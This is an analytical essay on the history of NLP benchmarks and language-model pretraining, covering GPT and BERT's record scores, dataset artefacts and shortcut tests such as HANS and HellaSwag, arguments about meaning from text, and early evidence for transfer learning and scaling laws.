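Accounts differ on which system first beat the human score on SuperGLUE. *DeBERTa* (2020) says that the Microsoft model it describes did so in December 2020, with a score of 89.9. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, names a Google system that scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, a day before a combination of DeBERTa models scored 90.3. On either account, it happened about 20 months after SuperGLUE was released.

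A lead of 0.1 points means little when the human score is an estimate. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) calls SuperGLUE's human baselines unreliable and notes that some of the testing used only 100 questions and the majority vote of five workers.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, asks a system to mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Its main measure, F1, gives partial credit for marking some of the right words. On the original version, the best entry before BERT already scored 91.7, against 91.2 for people, and BERT raised the record to 93.2. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added questions that the passage doesn't answer and that a system has to recognise as unanswerable. BERT raised the record on this version from 78.0 to 83.1, closing 44% of the gap to the human score of 89.5. That was less than half the share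 it closed on SWAG. In May 2019 Nangia and Bowman described models built on BERT as extremely close to people, and *DeBERTa* later reported 90.7.

### What produced the gains

Radford and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer by training variants of GPT and comparing their average scores on eight of the GLUE tasks.

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT | 74.7 |
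| LSTM in place of the transformer, with pretraining | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 |

Removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, and replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. The second figure may overstate the transformer's advantage, since the LSTM had only one layer. The drop from removing pretraining varied widely by task. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 393,000 training examples, the score fell by about six points. On a sentence-similarity task with about 7,000 examples, it fell from 82.0 to 30.9. This fits the finding from computer vision that pretraining helps most when labelled data are scarce.

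Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 labelled examples per task, and it scored 68.5 on GLUE. That nearly equals the best score of any system before GPT, although those systems could use up to several hundred thousand examples per task. With at most 5,000 examples per task, BERT scored 75.8, which beat GPT fine-tuned on all the training examples.

The averages in the first version of the BERT paper are the most convenient numbers for comparing GPT with BERT, but they differ from the official GLUE scores.

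| System | Average in the BERT paper | Official GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each task | 74.0 | none |
| GPT | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| BERT, smaller version | 79.6 | not given |
| BERT, larger version | 81.9 | 80.4 |

The main reason for the difference is WNLI. Devlin and colleagues left it out of their average because every trained system had scored lower on it than always giving the more common answer would. In their official entry, they gave that answer throughout and scored 65.1%. In the task scores that Nangia and Bowman list for BERT, all nine tasks average 80.5, and the eight without WNLI average 82.5. Devlin and colleagues' average also counts MNLI's two test sets as separate tasks and uses only one measure for tasks that have two.

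As the top row of the table shows, GPT beat the best earlier system by 3.9 points on the official scale. But that system had to do all nine tasks, and different systems held the records on different tasks. Against the best specialist on each task, GPT's average lead was 1.2 points, and it lost to the specialists on judging film reviews and on two of the smaller datasets. It was new for one model to match the specialists as a group with almost no adaptation.

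The smaller version of BERT, which has about as many parameters as GPT, added 4.4 points. Devlin and colleagues credited most of this gain to their two training tasks, gap-filling and next-passage prediction. But the comparison with GPT was not fully controlled, because BERT also learned from four times as much text, processed four times as many words in each training step and used a learning rate chosen separately for each task.

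BERT's designers therefore trained further variants on BERT's own data. The smaller BERT scored 84.4 on MNLI. A variant without the passage task scored 83.9, and one that lacked the task and read only from left to right scored 82.1. GPT had also scored 82.1, though on different questions, so the extra text seems to have added little on MNLI. Training the model to fill gaps accounted for most of the improvement. The evidence for the passage task was weaker, and Facebook and University of Washington researchers dropped the task when they built RoBERTa in 2019 because it made results worse, Quanta Magazine reported. They also got large gains from more data and longer training, so BERT's designers had not exhausted the benefits of either.

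The last 2.3 points came from size, since both versions of BERT were trained on the same text. The larger one did better on every GLUE task, including those with little labelled data. It scored 60.5 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with 8,500 training examples, while the smaller one scored 52.1. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show that very large models also help on tasks with very little labelled data, provided the models have had enough pretraining. Before 2018, one might have expected such a large network to memorise a small dataset and do badly on new examples.

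### Was 2018 a discontinuity?

A jump can look large only because nobody compared it with the usual pace. The research group AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for evidence about the future of AI, measures jumps in years of earlier progress. One fits a line to past records, extends it to the date of the new result and calculates

years ahead = (new result − result the trend predicted) / yearly progress before

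AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and a large discontinuity if it equals more than a hundred. The number of years depends on the scale used, because a trend that is straight in percentage points will be curved in, say, the logarithm of the error.

The 2012 ImageNet result is a useful test of this method. The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, so the trend predicted 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error was 15.3%, which is 8.1 points lower, or about 3.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of ten years or more, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. A trend based on two contests is weak evidence, but the result that gave "ImageNet moments" their name appears to have been only a few years ahead of the trend.

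SWAG can't be tested this way because the formula needs a yearly rate of progress, and SWAG had only one set of scores, from one paper, when BERT arrived. GLUE had slightly more data. If 68.9 is taken as the score for April 2018 and GPT's 72.8 as the score for June, progress was about two points a month. Extending that line to October predicts 80.6, close to BERT's actual score of 80.4. But two months is too short a period to establish a reliable trend, so the match is only weak evidence that BERT arrived on schedule.

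Older datasets are more informative, so the table lists BERT's eleven tasks by the age of their data. The earlier record is the best result before GPT for the GLUE tasks and the best result before BERT for the other three.

| Task | Year of data | Earlier record | BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names (CoNLL) | 2003 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 0.2 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 2005 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 3.3 |
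| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 2006–2009 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 8.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2013 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
| Marking answers (SQuAD 1.1) | 2016 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 2017 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 5.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2017 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 6.0 |
| Inference, large dataset (MNLI) | 2018 | 80.6 | 86.7 | 6.1 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 2018 | 82.3 | 91.1 | 8.8 |
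| Grammar (CoLA) | 2018 | 35.0 | 60.5 | 25.5 |
| Everyday scenes (SWAG) | 2018 | 59.2 | 86.3 | 27.1 |

The two largest gains are on datasets from 2018. Most gains on data from before 2017 are small, partly because years of work had left less room for improvement. The exception is RTE, where pretraining could help most because there are only 2,500 training examples.

Measuring the share of errors removed corrects for some of this. BERT removed 25% of the remaining errors on film reviews and 31% on MNLI. These shares are closer together than the gains in points, which were 1.7 and 6.1. Both are below the 37% that AlexNet removed using only the contest's images. BERT's share on SWAG was far higher, at 66%, but it is measured against an outdated record of 59%.

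SQuAD 1.1 has enough history for a rough comparison of BERT's gain with earlier progress. When Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford released the dataset in June 2016, their own first model had an F1 of 51.0. By early October 2018 the record was 91.7, an average gain of nearly 18 points a year. At that rate, BERT's 1.5-point gain equaled about a month of progress. Progress had slowed near the top, so the share of remaining errors removed is a fairer measure, and by that measure the gain equaled about three months. BERT was therefore far from a discontinuity on the one test here with a well-documented earlier trend. However, SQuAD already had more than 100,000 questions with answers, so pretraining had less to add there.

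Perplexity comes closest to a measure of progress that didn't change when the benchmarks did, because researchers had tested language models on the same standard texts for years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 such results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a laboratory could match the previous year's result with 35% of the computation. Growth in computation contributed even more to the improvement than better methods did.

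This describes rapid progress that began well before 2018 and continued after it. It is weaker evidence about 2018 itself, because the researchers fitted an average rate over the whole period, which would largely hide an unusually good year.

Test scores also rose gradually as perplexity fell. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in six sizes. From the smallest to the largest, perplexity fell from 5.84 to 3.23 and the MNLI score rose from 77.9 to 86.6, with a higher score at each lower perplexity. OpenAI likewise reported that as GPT's word prediction improved, the model got steadily better at tasks it had never trained on. Neither group described a threshold at which a language model suddenly became useful.

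The jump therefore most likely came from a change in how researchers used language models, which had already been improving for years. A forecaster who followed only the record scores on the tasks would have had little warning. Following only perplexity would have revealed the improvement in language models, but not that it was about to transfer to those tasks.

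## Did the higher scores mean better understanding of language?

Anyone who forecasts AI progress from benchmark scores assumes that the scores track an ability. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups checked this for the kinds of test on which BERT and related models did well. They found that many questions contained clues to the answers and that BERT had learned to use these clues. Larger models then did well on some of the harder tests these groups had built, so forecasters can misread the failures as easily as the record scores.

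### Questions that give away their answers

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its two largest datasets were SNLI and MultiNLI, which the GLUE benchmark calls MNLI. For both, paid workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three others, called hypotheses. One had to be true given the premise, one might be true, and one could not be true.

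One premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The true hypothesis was that there are at least three people on a loading dock. The possible one was that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it still got 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

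The clues, which the researchers called annotation artefacts, came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, workers often added "not" or "nobody". To write something possible, they made up a reason or a purpose, such as providing for a family. To write something true, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this. For a premise about two dogs in a field, their example of a true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" was the word most typical of true hypotheses in SNLI.

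Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which their program had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three existing systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But the program scores zero on the hard questions by definition, so a system that relied on the same clues would have done very badly on them. The existing systems must therefore have been using the premise as well.

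This work appeared in March 2018, before GPT and BERT, so forecasters already had a reason to discount high scores on natural language inference when the two models set their records.

### Two tests that BERT failed

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a system a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that link the reason to the claim. The system must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

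BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below people without training in the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) doubted that BERT could have the knowledge the task required, such as facts about search engines and monopolies. They retrained it on the warrants alone, without the arguments, and its best run still got 71%. The strongest clue was again the word "not". In the 64% of questions where only one warrant contained it, that warrant was right 61% of the time.

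To cancel out such clues, Niven and Kao added a mirror image of every question. The mirrored claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, which makes the other warrant right. A word that points to the right answer in one version points to the wrong answer in the other. With the mirrored questions added, BERT's best run scored 53%, when guessing would score 50%, and Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

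That verdict is fair for BERT trained on this dataset. But the dataset had only 1,210 training examples, and in five of the 20 runs BERT failed to learn even those. The result is weak evidence of what the same model could learn from more and better examples.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI used three shortcuts, each of which treats a hypothesis as true if its words appear in the premise in a certain way. For each shortcut, their test, HANS, has 10,000 questions generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer to half of them.

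| Shortcut: the hypothesis is true if... | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | BERT's score where the shortcut works | BERT's score where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
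| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The same BERT model scored 84% on MNLI. When McCoy and colleagues swapped subject and object, so that "The senators mentioned the artist" became "The artist mentioned the senators", the model got every question wrong. On a sample of HANS, online workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves, so they were not using the shortcuts.

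MNLI scores could hardly have revealed the problem. The training set has 2,158 examples that support the first shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions are less than 0.1% of the training set. If the test set is similar, a model could get all such cases wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of this was real learning, since BERT still got 98% on cases like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which does not establish that the lawyer saw the banker, when they left that type of sentence out of the added examples. But it scored 0% on passive sentences when they left those out. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed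 but that it had not learned from MNLI to apply that knowledge to inference.

### HellaSwag

SWAG, the test of everyday scenes on which BERT had nearly matched people, had the same weakness. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues retrained BERT on versions of SWAG with information removed. Given only the four endings, without the scene, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 86.7% on the full questions. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly better than the best ELMo-based system had done on the intact questions.

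BERT had mostly learned to distinguish human-written sentences from those written by a weak language model. Zellers and colleagues therefore rebuilt the test with stronger models. GPT wrote the wrong endings, and the larger version of BERT filtered out those it could easily identify as fake. The scenes came from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The WikiHow endings were two sentences long, which was long enough for GPT to write nonsense that people could detect but BERT could not. Workers then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic.

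In one of the 70,000 questions, a man takes out a bench stone and explains how to sharpen a knife. With complete confidence, BERT chose the ending in which he "uses a sharpener to smooth out the stone using the knife". In the sensible ending, he cuts slivers of paper to show how sharp the knife is.

BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. BERT's score was low partly because the researchers had selected wrong endings that fooled it. But GPT and the ELMo-based system did even worse, so the questions were also hard for models that hadn't been used to filter them. In another experiment, the researchers filtered some of the questions with the smaller BERT, and the larger one scored 63%. This suggested that a bigger model would regain some of the lost accuracy.

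Zellers and colleagues also fitted a line to the scores and pretraining compute of existing models. It implied that reaching the human score would take a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods or hardware improved. Most of the gap closed the same year, when RoBERTa, the longer-trained version of BERT, scored about 85%.

| System | Year of result | HellaSwag score |
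|---|---|---|
| Best ELMo-based system | 2019 | 33.3 |
| GPT | 2019 | 41.7 |
| BERT, larger version | 2019 | 47.3 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 85.2 |
| GPT-3, with a few examples in the prompt | 2020 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4, with ten examples in the prompt | 2023 | 95.3 |
| People | 2019 | 95.6 |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered HellaSwag questions without fine-tuning on the dataset. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the best models scored about as well as people on HellaSwag.

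HellaSwag also shared some of SWAG's defects. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found typing errors, ungrammatical text and questions with more than one reasonable answer. When they removed the scene or replaced it with meaningless text, more than 65% of the models' answers stayed the same. This suggests that the endings alone still reveal a lot, although an unchanged answer is not always correct. One likely reason is that a 2018 model wrote the wrong endings, and a modern model can recognise its nonsense without reading the scene. Chizhov and colleagues recommended against using the test in its current state and released a corrected subset.

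### Can text alone teach meaning?

All these objections concern particular tests, and better tests could answer them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument that does not depend on any test. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intentions, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) that link an expression to something a speaker can mean by it. Understanding e means recovering i. Bender and Koller argued that a language model cannot learn M from any amount of text, because its training text contains only the expressions.

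"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. The paper illustrates this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns, purely from patterns, how one islander replies to the other. The octopus then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander is fleeing from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears or sticks.

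Bender and Koller's argument covers less than readers often assumed. They explicitly exempted models fine-tuned on datasets such as those for reading comprehension, because the labels supply information beyond the text. BERT set all its records after fine-tuning of this kind. Bender and Koller also allowed that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, in the way that grammar reflects something about meaning.

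"Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, made one prediction that others could check. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had given answers that included seven, six and ten. The paper argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text. GPT-3 also learned only by predicting text, and in 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen found that it answered the paper's arithmetic questions correctly.

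Julian Michael described that test in his 2020 reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*, but did not think it settled the matter. If the claim is that a text-only learner will fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test, passing any particular test cannot refute it. He also thought the experiments were not a fair test of GPT-2, which had learned to continue web text, not to give correct answers. People are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk", so a good predictor of text will sometimes rate the false sentence as more likely even if it has the information to tell which is true.

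Michael's main objection was that a learner may need very little beyond text. Suppose the octopus has worked out from conversation where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to pale. If someone then shows it what those few scale words refer to, it can identify lavender the first time it sees it, having learned most of what it knows about the word from text.

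Michael made the same point about computer code. Bender and Koller had argued that a model trained only on programs could not learn what the programs do when they run. But public code contains many tests that give a function's expected result for a certain input, and a model has to work out that result to predict the next symbol in such a line. Bender and Koller had already written that a model able to use such lines has partial access to meaning, but Michael doubted that a model needed any special help from its designers to use them.

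He still thought their argument was a useful warning about using language models. A language model stores what people tend to write, which only partly overlaps with the truth, so someone who wants true answers must still find a way to ask for them.

Training methods have since moved away from the case that Bender and Koller described. The blog essay *Polly wants a better argument* points out that developers now also train models by running the models' code and rewarding them when it passes tests. Bender and Koller themselves accept that pairing expressions with real consequences can supply some meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* continues the philosophical dispute on other grounds. It argues that language models lack the kinds of intention that meaning requires, but accepts that people can gain knowledge from what the models write. On that view, a model could pass every benchmark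 without its words meaning anything, so the argument gives forecasters no reason to expect low scores.

### Old failures, cited as current

By 2021 some researchers had become so wary of hype that they made language systems look worse than they were. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collected papers that did this. Bowman knew the critics' case first-hand, because he had helped to build SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE and was a co-author of the 2018 study of annotation artefacts.

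His clearest example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, the question-answering test. On the harder of their two versions, the F1 score of the best system they examined fell from 81 to 39. In 2020 an award-winning paper cited the study as evidence about "current deep learning systems", but Jia and Liang had tested networks without pretraining. On the same version, the smaller BERT scored 64 and the smaller XLNet 69, so the error had fallen by about half by 2019.

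BERT itself later became the outdated model. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader of these papers would have compared the latest models' successes with the failures of models two or three years older. The age gap could matter a great deal. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, the Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96%.

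Bowman also criticised how researchers read scores on adversarial tests, whose questions people write to make a certain model fail. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for example, writers looked for inference questions that RoBERTa got wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on the dataset then scored about 43% in both rounds, hardly better than a version that saw only the hypotheses. It scored 71% in the first round, where writers had targeted BERT. Such scores can help researchers compare models, but they don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary language.

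He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say which model failed, whether much better ones exist and whether the test was meant to trick it. He did not propose the same rule for successes, which developers deliberately carry over from one generation of models to the next while trying to get rid of failures.

### Which problems lasted

Most of the failures that larger or better-trained models overcame were failures to answer particular questions, such as BERT's on Winograd schemas and HellaSwag, and GPT-2's on simple sums. HANS is different because McCoy and colleagues removed most of the problem by adding suitable training examples, without changing the model.

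Clues in the data have lasted longer, partly because using a bigger model doesn't remove them from an old dataset. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not", "nobody" and "never" point to contradictions in SNLI. The researchers reduced the influence of training examples that a model could answer confidently from the hypothesis alone. Without this correction, overall accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. An ordinary SNLI score is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model was trained to avoid the clues.

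New data can have the same flaw, even when a machine writes it. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports an experiment in which language models wrote the hypotheses instead of human workers. A BERT model trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone got 72% right on SNLI and 88% right on the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 had apparently reproduced the human workers' habits more consistently than the workers themselves.

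### Forecasting from such scores

The critics' evidence implies that a forecaster should check how well a system scores with part of each question missing. For SWAG, that check would have shown that BERT could answer three-quarters of the questions without the scene. But BERT would still have looked close to human, because adding the scene raised its score from 74.8% to 86.7%, which is 90% of the remaining distance to the human score of 88%. The weakness became clear only when researchers wrote new questions. A forecaster who expects an ability to be widely useful should therefore predict scores on tests that do not exist yet, and expect those scores to be lower at first.

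Bowman's evidence implies that such a drop may not last. BERT scored 47.3% on HellaSwag seven months after the SWAG results of October 2018 could have suggested that machines had nearly mastered everyday common sense. RoBERTa then closed 78% of the gap to human performance within the year, and GPT-4 closed almost all of the rest by March 2023.

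## What evidence before 2018 pointed to the change?

By the end of 2017, researchers had published most of the ideas that GPT and BERT later combined. Several groups had improved language systems by first training them to predict words, and a team at Baidu had shown that the prediction error fell in a regular way as the amount of training text grew. The same research gave good reasons to doubt that the method would work across the field.

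Language models existed long before 2018. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) dates a first era of large language models to 2005, when translation researchers built large models from n-grams (short sequences of words). The open question was whether training a model to predict words could help with a different task.

### Early results with language models

Some evidence dates from ten years before BERT. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) built a network to label who did what to whom in a sentence. They first trained a language model on 631 million words of Wikipedia, which took about a week on one computer. The model took in eleven words at a time and predicted whether the middle one was the original or a random substitute. They then started the labelling network from the model's word vectors.

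With vectors of 50 numbers, the network mislabelled 17.3% of words when it trained on the labelling task alone and 14.3% when the language model was added. The best earlier system mislabelled 16.4%. Joint training on three other tasks with labelled data, such as marking parts of speech, only brought the network's error down to 16.4%, so unlabelled text had helped more than extra labels. But the tasks shared only the word vectors, so the result supported reusing word vectors, which word2vec later made standard, much more than it supported reusing a whole network.

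In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015), at Google, trained an LSTM to predict the next word and then fine-tuned the whole network to classify documents. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, pretraining reduced the error from 13.5% to 7.64%, according to their table, although their text gives 8.98%. The best earlier result was 7.42%.

Dai and Le's other results made language modelling look less promising. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a document into a list of numbers and then reproduces the document from it, did better on IMDB, with an error of 7.24%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a smaller set of one-sentence reviews, pretraining a language model raised the error from 20.3% to 21.7%. An autoencoder also trained on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews lowered the error to 16.7%, but they reported no language model trained on those reviews. They suspected that language models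 did worse because predicting the next few words doesn't require remembering much of the document.

They also presented pretraining mainly as a way to stabilise LSTMs, which were hard to train on long texts. On a task of sorting Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories, a pretrained language model cut the error from 13.6% to 1.5%. Without pretraining, changing how the network used the labels during training cut it to 1.3%. A sceptical reader could have concluded that pretraining solved a technical problem that had other solutions.

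*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), a follow-up that Dai co-wrote, used only the language model and found it very effective on every dataset tested. Combining it with a second technique reduced the IMDB error to 5.9%.

In April 2017 OpenAI published a more striking result. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a type of LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier identified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to beat every earlier result.

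One of the network's 4,096 units, which became known as the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was positive or negative. By itself it classified 92.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. The network had learned to track sentiment without seeing any sentiment labels.

Radford and colleagues' model did much worse on text unlike product reviews. An older method was better at rating how closely two image captions were related in meaning. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the model's accuracy rose by little more than one point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, which Radford and colleagues called a "capacity ceiling". A program that counted short phrases did slightly better on the Yelp reviews.

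The result most useful to a forecaster came a month later. Peters, Ammar and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*, added features from frozen language models to a network that finds names in news text. Peters later led the work on ELMo, which extended this method. The team tried language models of different quality:

| Language models added | Perplexity | F1 on finding names |
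|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.87 |
| Small forward and backward models, trained only on the task's own text | 107 and 104 | 90.79 |
| Forward model | 47.7 | 91.40 |
| Larger forward model | 30.0 | 91.66 |
| Larger forward model and a backward model | 30.0 and 47.3 | 91.93 |

Among the forward models, those with lower perplexity had higher scores. The last system set a record, as did a similar one for dividing sentences into phrases. The gain in finding names was 3.4 points with 1% of the labelled data, compared with 1.1 points with all of it. Language models trained on news also raised the F1 for finding terms in scientific papers from 49.9 to 54.1, so the pretraining text did not have to closely resemble the task's text.

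When Peters and colleagues removed most of the task's own network and relied on the language models' features, the score fell to 88.2, well below that of the system with no language model. This suggested that a language model could assist a specialised network but not replace it. By the end of 2017, though, the ELMo paper was on a conference reviewing site.

### The bet on translation

Almost a year before Ruder's essay, *Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, August 2017) also drew the comparison with ImageNet, but proposed translation instead of language modelling as the equivalent of ImageNet. The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, trained an LSTM to translate English into German, kept the part that processes the English, and added its output to the usual word vectors.

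| Task | Word vectors only | With translation features |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 88.4 | 91.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Type of question, 50 categories | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Marking answers (SQuAD) | 76.0 | 79.5 |

More translation data raised the SQuAD score, from 76.5 with 30,000 sentence pairs to 79.5 with seven million. There was also reason to prefer translation to language modelling, because a translator has to preserve the whole meaning of a sentence. McCann and colleagues cited a study by Felix Hill and others in which translation networks captured similarity of meaning better than language models did.

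Their own tables contained evidence for language-model pretraining. Their system scored below OpenAI's byte-predicting model on the test data for both sets of film reviews, and on IMDB it also scored below the 2016 system that used language-model pretraining. These were only two tasks, and OpenAI's model had been trained on reviews, so in 2017 the comparison could not have settled which method was better. A later survey, *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), attributes the limits of the translation method to the cost of translated text. This disadvantage was foreseeable, but seven million sentence pairs were already available and the scores were still rising.

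### Evidence that transfer did not work

Mou, Meng and colleagues ran the most discouraging study, a systematic one called *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (2016). They trained networks on a large labelled dataset and then fine-tuned them on smaller ones, some for the same kind of task and others for a different kind.

| First task | Second task | Same kind of question? | Accuracy without transfer | With transfer |
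|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Other film reviews | Yes | 75.1 | 81.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Type of question | No | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Inference (SNLI) | Inference, small dataset | Yes | 70.9 | 76.3 |
| Inference (SNLI) | Paraphrases in news | No | 69.0 | 68.8 |

Mou and colleagues found that transfer raised accuracy by five or six percentage points when the tasks matched, but didn't help otherwise. When they froze the layers trained on film reviews, the network classified only 55.6% of questions correctly by type. In vision, frozen layers had remained mostly useful even when transferred between man-made and natural objects. Mou and colleagues concluded that transfer in language, unlike in vision, depends largely on how similar the tasks are in meaning. Training on both tasks at once didn't help either.

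This did not rule out pretraining on word prediction, and the researchers said they were studying only pretraining on labelled data. A network that learns to separate good reviews from bad ones can discard everything else in the text, including whatever distinguishes a question about a place from one about a number. A language model can discard less, because almost any detail can affect which word comes next. The networks in the study were also small, with 100 numbers per layer.

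Their paper also contains a hint in favour of language models. They reread Collobert and Weston's 2008 results and argued that the gains came mainly from the pretrained word vectors, while the labelled tasks improved accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.21 points. In the original table, however, adding the labelled tasks to the language model raised the error by those amounts. On either reading, the labelled tasks contributed almost nothing, and the useful vectors came from a language model.

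Other evidence against pretraining was harder to explain away, because it involved unlabelled text. Skip-thought vectors, introduced in 2015, came from a network trained on books to predict the sentences before and after a given one. When McCann and colleagues added these vectors to a system that already had word and character features, its scores fell on all five tasks they tried. They pointed out that skip-thought compresses a sentence into a single list of 4,800 numbers, whereas their method keeps a separate list for each word. That was a plausible explanation, but the choice of books as training text could equally have been the cause.

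Radford and colleagues partly blamed the books, writing that it was "unrealistic to expect a model trained on a corpus of books", mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Fourteen months later Radford's team released GPT, which had learned from books. After fine-tuning, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.3% accuracy, almost as good as the model trained on 82 million product reviews. The earlier remark was about frozen networks, so GPT did not strictly refute it. Still, Radford, the researcher who came closest to the 2018 method, had publicly doubted the year before that books, one of its main ingredients, were suitable training data for this task.

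### The power law of December 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, asked how fast error falls as training data grow. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, they used about 50 years of graphics-processor time on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For language modelling they trained networks on between 0.1% and 40% of a collection of a billion words, and enlarged the networks as the data grew. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

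ε(m) = α m^β

Here ε is the error, which for a language model is its loss, and m is the amount of training data. The constant α depends on the task and the network's design. The exponent β is negative and determines how quickly the error falls as data increases. For models that predict words, β was about −0.066. Different recurrent designs had different values of α but almost the same β, so a better design lowered the whole curve without making it much steeper.

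Suppose a language model has a loss of 4.0, which is a perplexity of about 55. With ten times as much text and a suitably larger network, the formula predicts

4.0 × 10^(−0.0656) = 4.0 × 0.86 = 3.44

or a perplexity of about 31. Another tenfold increase gives a loss of 2.96 and a perplexity of about 19. To halve the original loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. The curve must flatten at some point, because nobody can predict every word with certainty, but Hestness and colleagues had not reached that point on any real task.

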